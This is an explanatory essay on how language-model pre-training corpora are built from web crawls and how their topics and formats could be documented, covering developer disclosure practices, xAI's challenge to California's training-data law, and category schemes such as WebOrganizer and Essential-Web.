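# Documenting the topics and formats in AI pre-training data

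## What a pre-training corpus is and what it means to document one

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In pre-training, the first stage of building the model, the developer runs trillions of tokens of ordinary writing through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, so that its predictions better match the text. Later stages turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The pre-training corpus is the text used in the first stage. Documenting a corpus means describing its contents clearly enough that someone who never opens the files can tell what kind of text the model learned from.

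Most of that text comes from the web. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawlers. But crawling at scale takes a lot of money and skill, so many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of copies of web pages collected since 2007 (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, *The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024). One recent instalment holds 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (site names such as example.org), all gathered in two weeks (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). A corpus usually combines many instalments; FineWeb, which Penedo and colleagues built, draws on 96.

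### One page, from crawl to corpus

Suppose a hospital puts up a page called "Preparing for your operation". It tells patients when to stop eating, which medicines to pause and what to pack.

Common Crawl's crawler fetches the page and stores its raw HTML, the code from which a browser draws it. The archive also has an index with a row for each page. According to *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, a guide to that index, the row gives the host name, the language, the file type and whether the fetch worked. Nothing in that list tells a user what the page is about. (In 2025 Common Crawl added a separate set of labels from IBM, the GneissWeb annotations, which cover quality and categories such as medicine and education.)

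Text extraction comes next. A program pulls the readable text out of the HTML and drops the menus, the cookie notice and the footer. Common Crawl offers a text version of its pages, but Penedo and colleagues found that it kept too much menu text and boilerplate, and a model they trained on the output of a stricter extractor scored better. Extraction also removes the page's layout and links. A person looking at the hospital's site could tell at a glance what sort of page this was, but every later step, including labelling, has only the plain text and perhaps the web address.

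Heuristic filters then discard pages using simple rules about their surface features. They remove pages with addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, pages in the wrong language, pages that are very short or full of symbols, and pages that repeat themselves. *Olmo 3* (2025) is the technical report on a family of fully open models, meaning that the developer, the Allen Institute for AI, releases the training data and code along with the parameters. In that project, this step reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, partly because the filters kept only English.

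Rules this crude can remove a good page. FineWeb's filters delete any document in which 12% of lines or fewer end in punctuation, and any in which at least 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters. A line such as "No food after midnight" is 22 characters long and has no full stop. If the hospital wrote its guide as a checklist of such lines, the filters would delete it, though they would keep the same advice written in full sentences.

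Deduplication removes copies. Say the hospital belongs to a group, and five sister hospitals publish the same guide under their own headers. To find near-copies like these, Penedo and colleagues cut each document into overlapping runs of five words, reduced the runs to numerical fingerprints and compared these, aiming to catch documents at least 75% alike. They kept one document at random from each cluster of copies, while the Olmo 3 developers kept the one with the latest crawl date. Either way, one copy of the guide survives, with whichever hospital's name it happened to have. Removing copies reduced the number of Olmo 3 web pages from 38.7 billion to 9.7 billion.

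FineWeb's developers deliberately removed fewer duplicates. Deduplicating across all 96 crawls left 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on that text hardly improved. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models, so they chose that method, and further rules reduced the total to 15 trillion. An unchanged hospital page can therefore appear in FineWeb dozens of times, once for every crawl that captured it, and any token count will include each copy.

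The remaining pages then go through a quality filter, a program that scores documents and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The filter's makers decide what counts as quality. For FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a large model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, focusing on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. They trained a small model to imitate the ratings, ran it over the whole corpus and kept pages scoring 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, used a filter that gives higher scores to pages resembling answers to instructions or high-scoring posts from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, and kept the top 10%. Their final corpus, DCLM-Baseline, has 3.8 trillion tokens from a raw pool of 240 trillion. The hospital guide might pass one of these filters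 and fail the other. The choice of filter also changes the balance of topics in the corpus.

The last step is mixing, which sets how much of each kind of text goes into training. The Olmo 3 developers sorted their web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels, giving 480 groups. They trained many small trial models on different blends, used the results to set a share for each topic, and then repeated the best pages within each topic. In one example from their report, the bottom 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times. So the hospital guide could appear in the final mix seven times, once, or not at all. The pool before mixing held 8.14 trillion tokens of web text and the mix held 4.51 trillion, in different proportions, so anyone documenting a corpus has to state whether they are describing the pool or the mix.

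### Source, topic and format

We can describe the hospital's page in three ways. Its source is where it came from, either the hospital's website or, one level up, Common Crawl. Its topic is what it is about, here health. Its format is what kind of document it is.

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) defines a page's format by its style, intent and venue. The formats in its labelling scheme, WebOrganizer, include tutorials and customer support. A tutorial has to contain the actual instructions, which the surgery guide does. But guides specific to a website's own products or services go under customer support, and the surgery guide belongs there because it covers which entrance to use and which ward to ring. A general article with much the same advice on getting ready for surgery would be a tutorial.

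Pages on the same topic can have different formats. The rule about not eating before an anaesthetic appears in hospital guides, news stories, research papers, patients' blogs and forum threads. All of these pages are about health, but they differ in who wrote them, for whom and how carefully, and a table of topics alone doesn't show those differences.

### Why lists of sources stopped being informative

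For some years, a list of sources described a corpus fairly well, because developers built corpora from named collections. The Pile, a well-known corpus from 2020, combined 22 datasets, only one of which came from Common Crawl, as Turski and colleagues (2023) note in *CCpdf*. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) lists the training mixture for OpenAI's GPT-3: 60% filtered Common Crawl, 22% from a collection called WebText2, 8% from each of two collections of books, and 3% Wikipedia. More than half of that mixture is already web text from unidentified sites, but the list still gives a reader some idea of the rest.

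Demand for text then outgrew the collections. FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline each contain trillions of tokens, all from Common Crawl, and Wettig and colleagues point out that neither comes with a summary of its contents. Penedo and colleagues did sort samples of FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu into topic clusters, but only to show how the two differ. There was also less reason to keep adding the old collections. Li and colleagues tried replacing a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code, and questions and answers from Stack Exchange. This raised the average score on their core set of tests from 23.7 to 25.9 when the rest of the text came from a weaker web corpus, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when the rest came from DCLM-Baseline. The result suggests that careful filtering of web text can provide much of the benefit that named collections used to provide, but the models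 were small and the drop was modest, so it doesn't prove that those collections are useless.

Developers still use some of them. About a quarter of the Olmo 3 mix comes from sources such as academic PDFs, code and mathematics, with Wikipedia and Wikibooks making up 0.04%. The remaining 76.1% has a single row in the paper's source table, which lists the source as "Common Crawl" and the type as "Web pages". *Olmo 3* charts the topics of those pages elsewhere, which is more than most developers do, but a reader with only the source table would know almost nothing about three quarters of the text.

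A list of the websites in a corpus would be too long to read and would reveal little about the contents. In a 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl, small by current standards, Wettig and colleagues found about 18,500 website names with more than 1,000 documents each and another 14.7 million with fewer. A single name can also cover many kinds of pages. A hospital's site may include job adverts, press releases and a page about insurance, and the WebOrganizer rules assign the insurance page to finance and business.

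### Earlier ways of documenting data

The idea that a dataset should come with a written description is older than these corpora. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed it from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and recommended uses. Their datasheet covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection method and suitable uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still advises against admitting any training dataset to a registry without a datasheet.

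One can answer the questions in the section on composition correctly for web text without showing what topics the text covers. *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reproduces the questions: what the items in the dataset represent, how many there are, and whether the dataset is complete or a sample of something larger. For the Olmo 3 web pool, one could correctly answer "web documents", "9.7 billion" and "a sample of the public web", but a reader would still not know whether the corpus contains much medical text.

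In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) focus on the people behind the text. They were concerned about the effects of using language from one population to build technology for another, and they proposed a standard form of description, the data statement, to make such mismatches visible. In a web crawl, information about these people is often missing. The hospital guide, for example, probably has no named author.

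Dodge and colleagues made one of the first serious attempts to document a corpus of this kind after the fact. They examined C4, a cleaned version of an April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot with 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, looking at its metadata, the text it included and the text its filters had removed. The largest single website was patents.google.com. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so a good part of the patthe English patent text was probably machine-translated. In a sample of 175,000 addresses, 51.3% of pages were hosted in the United States, while India, with its tens of millions of English speakers, had 3.4% as many pages as the US. Server location is only a rough guide to where a writer lives, but that imprecision is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

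Their most quoted finding concerns the blocklist used to filter C4, which removed every document containing any of its "bad" words. The list included "sex", so the filter would have removed a hospital guide that told patients how soon they could have sex after an operation. Only 31% of the removed documents that Dodge and colleagues sampled fell into largely sexual clusters, and other clusters dealt with medicine, science and law. The filter also removed 42% of the documents that a dialect classifier labelled African American English, against 6.2% of those it labelled White-aligned English. The classifier was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are approximate.

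Dodge and colleagues sorted the deleted text by subject, but not the text that stayed. A composition table describes the text in a corpus by giving the share in each topic, each format or each combination of topic and format. Here are three rows from the table Wettig and colleagues made for their 200-billion-token sample.

| Topic | What it includes | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Social issues, campaigns, legislation, geopolitics | 7.9% |
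| Health | Medicine, wellness, mental health, nutritional and veterinary science | 6.5% |
| Science & Technology | Physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics, engineering | 4.1% |

The hospital guide would count towards the 6.5%. The full table has 24 topics, and a companion table gives shares for 24 formats. Pairing each topic with each format produces 576 cells, one of which would show how much of the corpus is health advice that organisations wrote for the people who use their services.

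## What developers publish about their data, and why they hold back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the accompanying document described the sources of the training data in one sentence, which listed "information that is publicly available on the internet", information from partner companies, and information that users, trainers and researchers had provided or generated. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from a European think tank, prints that sentence beside the equivalent passages for Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models. The other two passages are longer, but none of the three gives any figures, so readers could not even start to fill in a composition table from them.

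### How much developers disclose

Since 2023, a group of academics has scored AI companies on how much they make public. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index (a foundation model is a general-purpose model such as GPT-5) gives companies one point for each of 100 items of information they disclose, from the size of the training data to the rules for users. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and reported an average of 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of the first edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power behind their models, and what happens once the public starts using them.

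Some of the fall may come from changes to the Index. The researchers rewrote many of the indicators for 2025 and added companies, including xAI, whose low score alone pulled the average down by about two points. But companies in both editions also scored lower. Meta's score fell by 29 points, Mistral's by 37 and OpenAI's by 14, with smaller drops at Google, Anthropic and Amazon. The new indicators could explain part of those drops too, but they can't explain why AI21 Labs stopped publishing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model, as it had in 2024.

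The scores also depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher than the six, including Anthropic and Mistral, for which the researchers had to find the information themselves.

The best evidence on individual models is an audit from October 2026. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) applied 24 pre-training indicators from the Index to 41 releases from 17 model families, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Of the 41 releases, 27 were open-weight, meaning that people can download the parameters but get little else. The other 14, including Olmo 3, were fully open. The median release met six of the 24 indicators.

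| What the developer had to publish | Open-weight releases (of 27) | Fully open releases (of 14) | All (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the corpus | 23 | 14 | 37 |
| Where to get all the public and third-party data | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| The five largest public sources | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| Share of each main domain | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Share of each main language | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The domain criterion, "what is the composition of domains covered in the data?", comes closest to a composition table. Under the accompanying guidance, answers should be more specific than "internet data", such as "the proportion of data from e-commerce, social media, news, code, etc.", worked out from web addresses and given to one significant figure. "Domain" is a loose term here, because news and e-commerce pages are closer to formats than to topics, and sorting by address describes sources. A developer could therefore meet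 the criterion without reporting how much of the corpus is about a topic such as health.

Three in 41 is a very low count, but the audit's design could have pushed it in either direction. Islam and Zaman marked each criterion as met or unmet, with no partial credit. To meet the language criterion, a developer had to list every language that makes up at least 1% of the data, give each share to two significant figures and explain how it identified the languages. A report that did most of this scored zero, as did a release whose developer had described the same data earlier but hadn't said that the description still applied. On the other hand, the sample probably favours better-documented releases, since nearly every release in it had a technical report, and it contains no closed models such as GPT-5. ChatGPT scored the releases first, and both authors then checked every decision. The second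 author was reviewing existing records, so the audit doesn't independently measure how often two people would agree.

Newer releases were not reliably better documented. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found that the score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. The score for DeepSeek's releases fell from 6 points to 3.

### How Meta's account of Llama changed

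Meta's reports on its Llama models vary in how much they disclose about training data. The first, from 2023, listed seven sources with their shares of the training mix: Common Crawl (67%), C4 (15%), the code-sharing site GitHub (4.5%), Wikipedia (4.5%), books (4.5%), scientific preprints (2.5%) and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange (2%). The Llama 2 report described the data only as a new mix of publicly available sources. For Llama 3.1, in 2024, Meta published shares again, but for four categories of its own rather than for individual sources: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

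Llama 1 earned credit for naming its largest public sources but none for domain composition, because the list of sources doesn't show what topics the web pages covered. Web pages made up 82% of the mix, including C4, which is a cleaned web crawl.

Islam and Zaman also failed Llama 3.1 on domains, because they considered its four categories a broad training mixture and not a full account of what the corpus covered. The categories divide the text by subject, skill and language all at once. The hospital's guide to preparing for an operation would presumably count as general knowledge in English, along with politics, cookery and football. A Spanish version would presumably count as multilingual text, with nothing to show that it was about health. A reader can't tell from the 50% figure for general knowledge whether health makes up 1% of the corpus or 10%.

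A more lenient judge might have awarded Meta the point, since the guidance itself gives code as an example of a domain and four shares are certainly more specific than "internet data". Readers would still know little about half the corpus, though, because its label could cover almost anything.

Over the same three releases, Meta's score for describing its filtering went from full marks to none and back to full marks. The Llama 3.1 report explains in some detail how Meta cleaned its text but says much less than the first report about where the text came from. Llama's total score, which went from 10 to 6 to 8, doesn't show this difference between filtering and sources.

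### Why open data can still lack a description

Only three of the 14 fully open releases in the audit met the domain criterion, although all 14 came with enough information for outsiders to rebuild the corpus. The three belong to two families, one of which is Olmo 3, whose developers had already sorted their web pages by topic in order to mix them.

Even when a developer releases a corpus, anyone who wants to know how much of it concerns health must obtain the text or a fair sample of it, choose a set of categories, run a labelling program and check the labels. Few people who use a model will do that, and two teams that did would probably choose different categories and get different figures. Islam and Zaman similarly distinguish between working out an answer from released material and receiving an explicit account from the developer.

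*Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), a guide to the European Open Source AI Index, lists four things a developer might disclose and who would want each. A list of sources helps people check rights, the exact mixture helps those studying a model in theory, the filtering method helps those trying to reproduce it, and the full dataset helps those building on it. The index counts a model's data as open if any one of the four is disclosed, so a particular reader may still lack what they need. Even all four may not show what the text is about, because mixtures are often just lists of sources, as Llama 1's is.

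### The reasons xAI has given

Developers seldom explain why they publish so little. The most detailed explanation comes from xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI), which sued to block California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013). The law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. xAI set out its reasons in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

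The main reason for holding back is competition. Developers all know the obvious sources, xAI argues, so an advantage comes from the ones that rivals have missed. For legal text, it says, many developers will collect documents from the courts' own websites, but fewer may think of Justia, a free legal website, or the Government Publishing Office, and those that do can train a better model. If they had to name their sources, rivals would collect the same text. xAI also argues that disclosing the size of its datasets would help competitors spot gaps in their own, and that disclosing its cleaning methods would reveal what kind of data it thinks works best. It also wants to protect its chosen balance between public and non-public sources and between text, images and audio, citing an earlier ruling that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret.

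This argument is serious because finding good text costs money, and a company that has to publish what it finds saves its rivals some of the work. IBM's score of 95 shows that a commercial developer can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But Wan and colleagues found that companies selling mainly to other businesses were much more open than those selling to consumers, so openness may win IBM customers that it would not win for the maker of a consumer chatbot.

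xAI also objects to the burden. To comply fully, it says, it would have to find, collect and summarise information about the datasets behind every model it has released since 2022. S.T.O.P. (2026), a campaign group, gives the reply from the law's supporters, which is that xAI has identified no concrete burden and has already complied without apparent harm to its business. (xAI did post a short disclosure, though it says the state might find it inadequate.)

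California's law doesn't require topic shares, so producing them would be extra work, but it may not be much, because a developer can estimate them from a sample. If 6.5% of the documents in a corpus are about health and the developer labels 10,000 documents chosen at random, the standard error, or how far the estimate typically strays by chance, is the square root of 0.065 × 0.935 ÷ 10,000, which is about 0.25 percentage points. About 95% of such samples would give a figure between 6% and 7%. This calculation leaves out labelling mistakes, and estimating shares of tokens would take a larger sample because documents vary so much in length. Even so, labelling a few tens of thousands of documents costs very little compared with training a large model.

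Finally, xAI says the information wouldn't help consumers because they care about how well a model performs, not the technical details of its datasets. That may be true of most people choosing a chatbot, but it is less convincing for a hospital or school deciding whether to rely on one, because performance tests can't cover every question their staff will ask.

### How the trade-secret claim has fared in court

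xAI filed its suit on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It made three claims under the US Constitution. Forcing it to publish trade secrets without payment would be a taking of private property, the requirement would compel it to speak, and the law was too vague about what a "dataset" is and how detailed a summary has to be. The company asked for a preliminary injunction, an order stopping California from enforcing the law against it until the case is over. To get one, it had to show that it was likely to win.

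Some lawyers doubted xAI's property claim from the start. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) argued in January that the claim depended on how much detail the state would demand. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted very general summaries without apparent difficulty. If California accepted those, xAI would have to explain why a similar summary would reveal its secrets. Sokhansanj did think it helped xAI that the law covers models released before it existed, when developers had more reason to expect to keep such information private.

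Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found that xAI had said too little about its own. In its complaint, xAI conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use" and didn't allege that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

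A company can't easily prove in public that it has a secret worth keeping, but courts can keep evidence confidential. In its own motion, xAI cites an order that protected training data in a copyright case against OpenAI. xAI could have tried to describe its datasets under similar protection.

xAI came closer to succeeding with its free speech claim. The judge thought the summaries probably counted as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a product. US courts allow governments to regulate commercial speech more freely than other speech. On that basis, xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, but it needed to show that it was likely to win. The judge found it hard to believe that no consumer could use information about training data. On the claim that the law was vague, the judge noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent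 trouble.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November 2026. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that xAI told the court that even a partial account of its sources could tip off rivals. California replied that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret that the law would make it publish. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, pressed the state's lawyer on where its power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. For now the law remains in force and the original case is on hold, and the appeal will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief.

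Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling on speech could undo other AI disclosure laws. A ruling on the trade-secret claim would have much less effect on other laws, because that claim depends on what a particular company has and how much it would have to reveal. No court has yet decided whether a general description of training data would expose a trade secret.

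### Motives that outsiders suggest

Copyright is the motive critics can most easily support with evidence, though xAI didn't rely on it. A developer that lists the books and magazines in its corpus gives their owners a reason to sue and some of the proof they need. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Developers can be slow to name works even in court. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that, at a hearing in September 2026, a judge doubted that Meta had identified all the magazines it trained on. Meta had named nine issues from a span of 17 years, which the judge said "seems rather fanciful to me".

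The reply is that a developer's legal risk is a poor reason for the public to accept secrecy. Publishing a list of the works used does limited damage if the training was lawful, and the owners have a right to know if it wasn't. The developer still has an incentive to stay quiet. A table of topics gives owners much less to use against the developer, because it identifies no works. A table of formats might be slightly riskier. If a tenth of a corpus were news articles, a newspaper could cite the figure as evidence that journalism was important in training the model, though it would still have to show that its own articles were included.

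Open Future suggests that companies may also have been buying time and waiting for one another to publish first. When its piece appeared in December 2025, the EU already required a public summary of training content but wouldn't start enforcing the rule until August 2026. These motives could explain a delay of some months, but not the brief descriptions companies gave before the rule existed.

Open Future also suggests that developers all pre-train on much the same text, whatever public data they can get, and would rather not say so. Full disclosures would then contain almost identical lists of websites. Open Future presents this as an open secret and offers no measurements, but xAI's concession about overlapping datasets is consistent with it. A company that credits its success to its data would have reason to dislike such a comparison. If Open Future is right, a list of sources contains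 few secrets, and the trade-secret argument against publishing one is weak.

Privacy and security also come up as possible reasons, though neither is among xAI's three claims. Web text is full of names, addresses and personal stories, and Islam and Zaman point out that researchers have recovered personal information from a model's output. Some developers also train on what their users type. Publishing the text itself could therefore expose people, and even a list of small websites might lead a reader to a support forum for patients with a rare disease. The security risk is that someone who knew which sites a developer collected, and when, could plant text there to influence the next model. These are good reasons to be careful with raw data and detailed lists of addresses, but they give almost no reason to withhold a figure such as the 6.5% of a corpus that is about health, because it doesn't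 identify any patient or website.

Openness can also bring embarrassment. In *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026) recall that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used dataset for training image models, and that the public knows this only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. The two lawyers, who filed a brief supporting California, use the case to argue for disclosure, but a cautious company lawyer could see it as a reason not to release data. A composition table wouldn't have revealed the material in individual files, because it only describes broad topics.

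Many developers may not describe what their corpora are about simply because they have never measured it. The ordinary steps of building a corpus don't require it. The audit also offers some support for this explanation. Eleven of the 14 fully open releases did not meet the domain criterion, although their developers had little left to hide, having already made the text available or explained how to rebuild it. Some may have thought that releasing the data made a table of domains unnecessary, but most likely they never made one.

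It is harder to believe that the largest companies haven't measured the composition of their training data. Meta gave shares for four categories of Llama 3.1's data, so it must have had some way of assigning text to them. Any developer that deliberately sets the balance of its training mix also needs figures of some sort, though outsiders can't tell whether those figures would amount to a table of topics. If a company admitted that it hadn't measured composition, the admission would still be useful, since customers and regulators could then ask it to start.

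### What a table of topic shares would give away

Competitive value is harder to dismiss as a reason for withholding details, and Open Future's suggestion strengthens it. If every developer starts from roughly the same public text, their corpora differ because developers keep different parts of it and use different amounts of each kind. A table of topic shares shows the result of those choices, and it might save a rival some of the trial runs that the Olmo 3 developers needed to find a good balance. So a developer could consistently say that its topic shares are secret even though its list of websites is not.

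The shares alone wouldn't help a rival much, however. Two corpora can both be 6.5% health text while one draws on careful medical guides and the other on adverts for supplements. A mixture that suits one corpus may also be bad for another, as Li and colleagues found when they mixed Wikipedia and books into a weaker and a stronger web corpus. A competitor that copied the percentages would still need to find the right pages and test whether the balance suited them.

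Whitmer and Rashkovich compare California's required summary to an ingredient label on food. The comparison suits a topic table better than a list of sources, because a label shows what is in the packet without naming the suppliers or giving the recipe. But food labels generally list ingredients in order of weight and give few percentages, so a full topic table would reveal more than a label does.

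A developer worried about that could publish rounded figures. One significant figure is enough to meet the Index's domain criterion, and rounded that way, the shares that Wettig and colleagues measured would be 8% for politics and 4% for science and technology. A rival would learn roughly how the developer had balanced its corpus, but not the finer adjustments it had paid to work out. The figures would still be precise enough for someone who only wanted to know whether the model had learned from a lot of political writing.

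## Choosing the topic and format categories

A figure such as "8% politics" depends on how politics is defined. Wettig and colleagues' WebOrganizer scheme puts protests and the passage of laws under politics, policing under Crime & Law, and taxes under Finance & Business. Another scheme could categorize any of these differently, which would change the politics figure for the same corpus. Anyone making a composition table therefore has to settle the categories first and publish the definitions with the results.

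### Which properties to label

WebOrganizer gives each page two labels, one for topic and one for format. A single list that mixes different kinds of categories, as Meta's four categories for Llama 3.1 do, forces a choice when a page fits more than one. If "news" and "health" were on the same list, a newspaper report on a new vaccine could go under only one of them. With two lists, the report counts in full under both.

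A scheme can have more than two lists, or axes. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) adds education level to topic and format, with six steps from preschool to postgraduate. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) describes a scheme designed under the rule that labels should reflect properties of the text itself, not of a task the model will later perform. This rule is sensible for documentation too, because a label such as "written for schoolchildren" describes the page, while "helps with exam questions" is a guess about what a model will do with it.

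Categories also have to be based on properties the labeller can see. Bournonville, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Babbar26 main × genre*, sort web pages into five genres by their visible layout, so a shop's page of products in a grid is a List, whatever the shop sells. They could do this because they kept the original HTML. Most pre-training corpora hold only extracted text, so Wettig and colleagues limited themselves to categories that a model could work out from the text and the web address. Some of their formats still take guesswork. For example, Content Listing covers pages used for navigation, such as sitemaps and search results, but the extracted text no longer contains the links that would identify them.

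### How many categories

Wettig and colleagues wanted categories that people would recognise, that were few enough to take in together, and that each covered a reasonable share of the corpus. They began with existing ways of sorting the web, including the volunteer-built directory curlie.org, Google's advertising categories and Wikipedia's subject structure. They used these to draft broad categories, had Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model label sample pages, then read the labels and revised the definitions. After several rounds, they settled on 24 topics and 24 formats.

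| Axis | Categories |
|---|---|
| Topic | Adult; Art & Design; Crime & Law; Education & Jobs; Entertainment; Fashion & Beauty; Finance & Business; Food & Dining; Games; Hardware; Health; History; Home & Hobbies; Industrial; Literature; Politics; Religion; Science & Technology; Social Life; Software; Software Development; Sports & Fitness; Transportation; Travel |
| Format | About (Organisation); About (Personal); Academic Writing; Audio Transcript; Comment Section; Content Listing; Creative Writing; Customer Support; Documentation; FAQ; Knowledge Article; Legal Notices; Listicle; News (Organisation); News Article; Nonfiction Writing; Personal Blog; Product Page; Q&A Forum; Spam / Ads; Structured Data; Truncated; Tutorial; User Review |

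Merging categories brought the number down to 24. Mining, farming, manufacturing and utilities became Industrial, and mathematics became part of Science & Technology. Comment sections and discussion forums became one format because the model could not clearly distinguish them.

Merging categories hides differences within them. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025), which describes a much more detailed scheme, reports that mathematics makes up less than 0.5% of Common Crawl. Science & Technology, which includes mathematics, was 4.1% of the WebOrganizer sample. The two corpora differ, but at roughly those rates a developer could double the amount of mathematics and raise the category by only half a percentage point. The table would therefore be little help to someone trying to explain why a model was good at algebra. The merged comment category likewise combines arguments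 under a newspaper article with years of advice shared on a beekeepers' forum.

The 24 formats are also very uneven in size. Personal blogs make up 22.9% of the sample, while the six smallest formats together make up 4.1%, including 0.4% for FAQ pages. Splitting personal blogs into smaller categories might have been more informative than keeping FAQ pages separate. The topics are more balanced, ranging from 1.1% for Adult to 8.1% for Entertainment.

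More categories would capture finer differences between pages, but leave fewer labelled pages in each combination of topic and format. A labelled sample of 10,000 pages puts an average of about 17 in each of WebOrganizer's 576 combinations. With 60 topics and 60 formats, there would be 3,600 combinations, with an average of fewer than three pages in each. A developer that labels the whole corpus doesn't have this problem, but its published table still has to be small enough to read.

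Finer categories also tend to be harder to apply consistently. Bournonville and colleagues cite agreement scores for two earlier sets of hand-labelled web pages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For CORE, a set of English pages, agreement was 0.66 with 8 main categories and 0.53 with 56 subcategories. But agreement for GINCO, a Slovene set, was 0.71 with 24 categories, higher than for CORE with 8. The pages and annotators were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that agreement doesn't depend only on the number of categories.

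### Flat lists and hierarchies

WebOrganizer's categories have no subcategories. Hojel and colleagues at Essential AI instead used a hierarchy for subject matter, borrowed from the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain counterpart to the Dewey Decimal system used in libraries. The first digit gives one of ten broad subjects, and the second and third narrow it, so 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. A reader can start with the figures for the ten broad subjects and look at narrower ones only where they matter.

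The finer levels are useful for finding rare material. Hojel and colleagues picked 42 websites they judged to be almost entirely about mathematics, with 16,199 pages in their sample of Common Crawl. Selecting every page labelled 51, the code for mathematics, recovered 98% of those pages and kept only 0.5% of the whole sample. WebOrganizer can't isolate mathematics this way because its nearest category also includes physics, biology and engineering.

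Models label finer categories less consistently. When Hojel and colleagues compared their chosen annotator model with two stronger models on 2,017 random pages, the agreement score was 0.88 at the first level, 0.81 at the second and 0.64 at the third. A table of third-level categories would look precise, but capable models often disagree on the labels behind it.

Using a library classification also means adopting the way libraries arrange knowledge. Medicine is 61, so at the top level the hospital's guide to preparing for an operation counts as technology and engineering. Computer science is 004, which falls under general works and libraries. Publishing only the ten top-level figures would therefore give no share for health and would group programming tutorials with encyclopaedias. Publishing the second level fixes both problems but requires up to a hundred rows.

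Splitting only the topic that matters takes less work. *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), a study of web data for medical models, uses an annotation prompt that assigns each health page exactly one of 15 subtopics. A hospital assessing a general model could ask for a similar breakdown of the health row and leave the other 23 rows as they are. Wettig and colleagues likewise suggest splitting science and technology into its disciplines.

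### The twelve fields of Essential-Web

Hojel and colleagues attach twelve labels to each page. Three give its subject, one for each level. Two give the page type, one using WebOrganizer's 24 formats and the other using the company's own list, which has categories for machine-generated text and for government and political pages. Two come from Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning objectives that teachers use, and describe the kind of knowledge on the page and the mental work involved. Three rate reasoning depth, education level and technical correctness. The last two record faults from text extraction, such as leftover HTML, a paragraph that breaks off, or a reference to a missing table.

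The extraction labels are worth having because they provide information that an ordinary topic table doesn't. If extraction dropped the dosage tables from a corpus's health pages, you couldn't tell from the health share alone.

Hojel and colleagues set out five criteria for a good scheme:

- **Orthogonality:** each field should add information that the others don't already give.
- **Expressivity:** the labels should be fine enough to pick out many different kinds of text.
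- **Correctness:** annotators should give the same page the same label far more often than chance would.
- **Efficiency:** a fast program should be able to apply the labels to billions of pages.
- **Effectiveness:** data chosen with the labels should produce better models.

The first four also apply to documentation. The fifth fits Essential AI's purpose, which was to let developers assemble training sets quickly, but it is a poor test for a public record. A school or a regulator could care a great deal about how much of a corpus is pornography or political campaigning, even if the label didn't improve a model's test scores.

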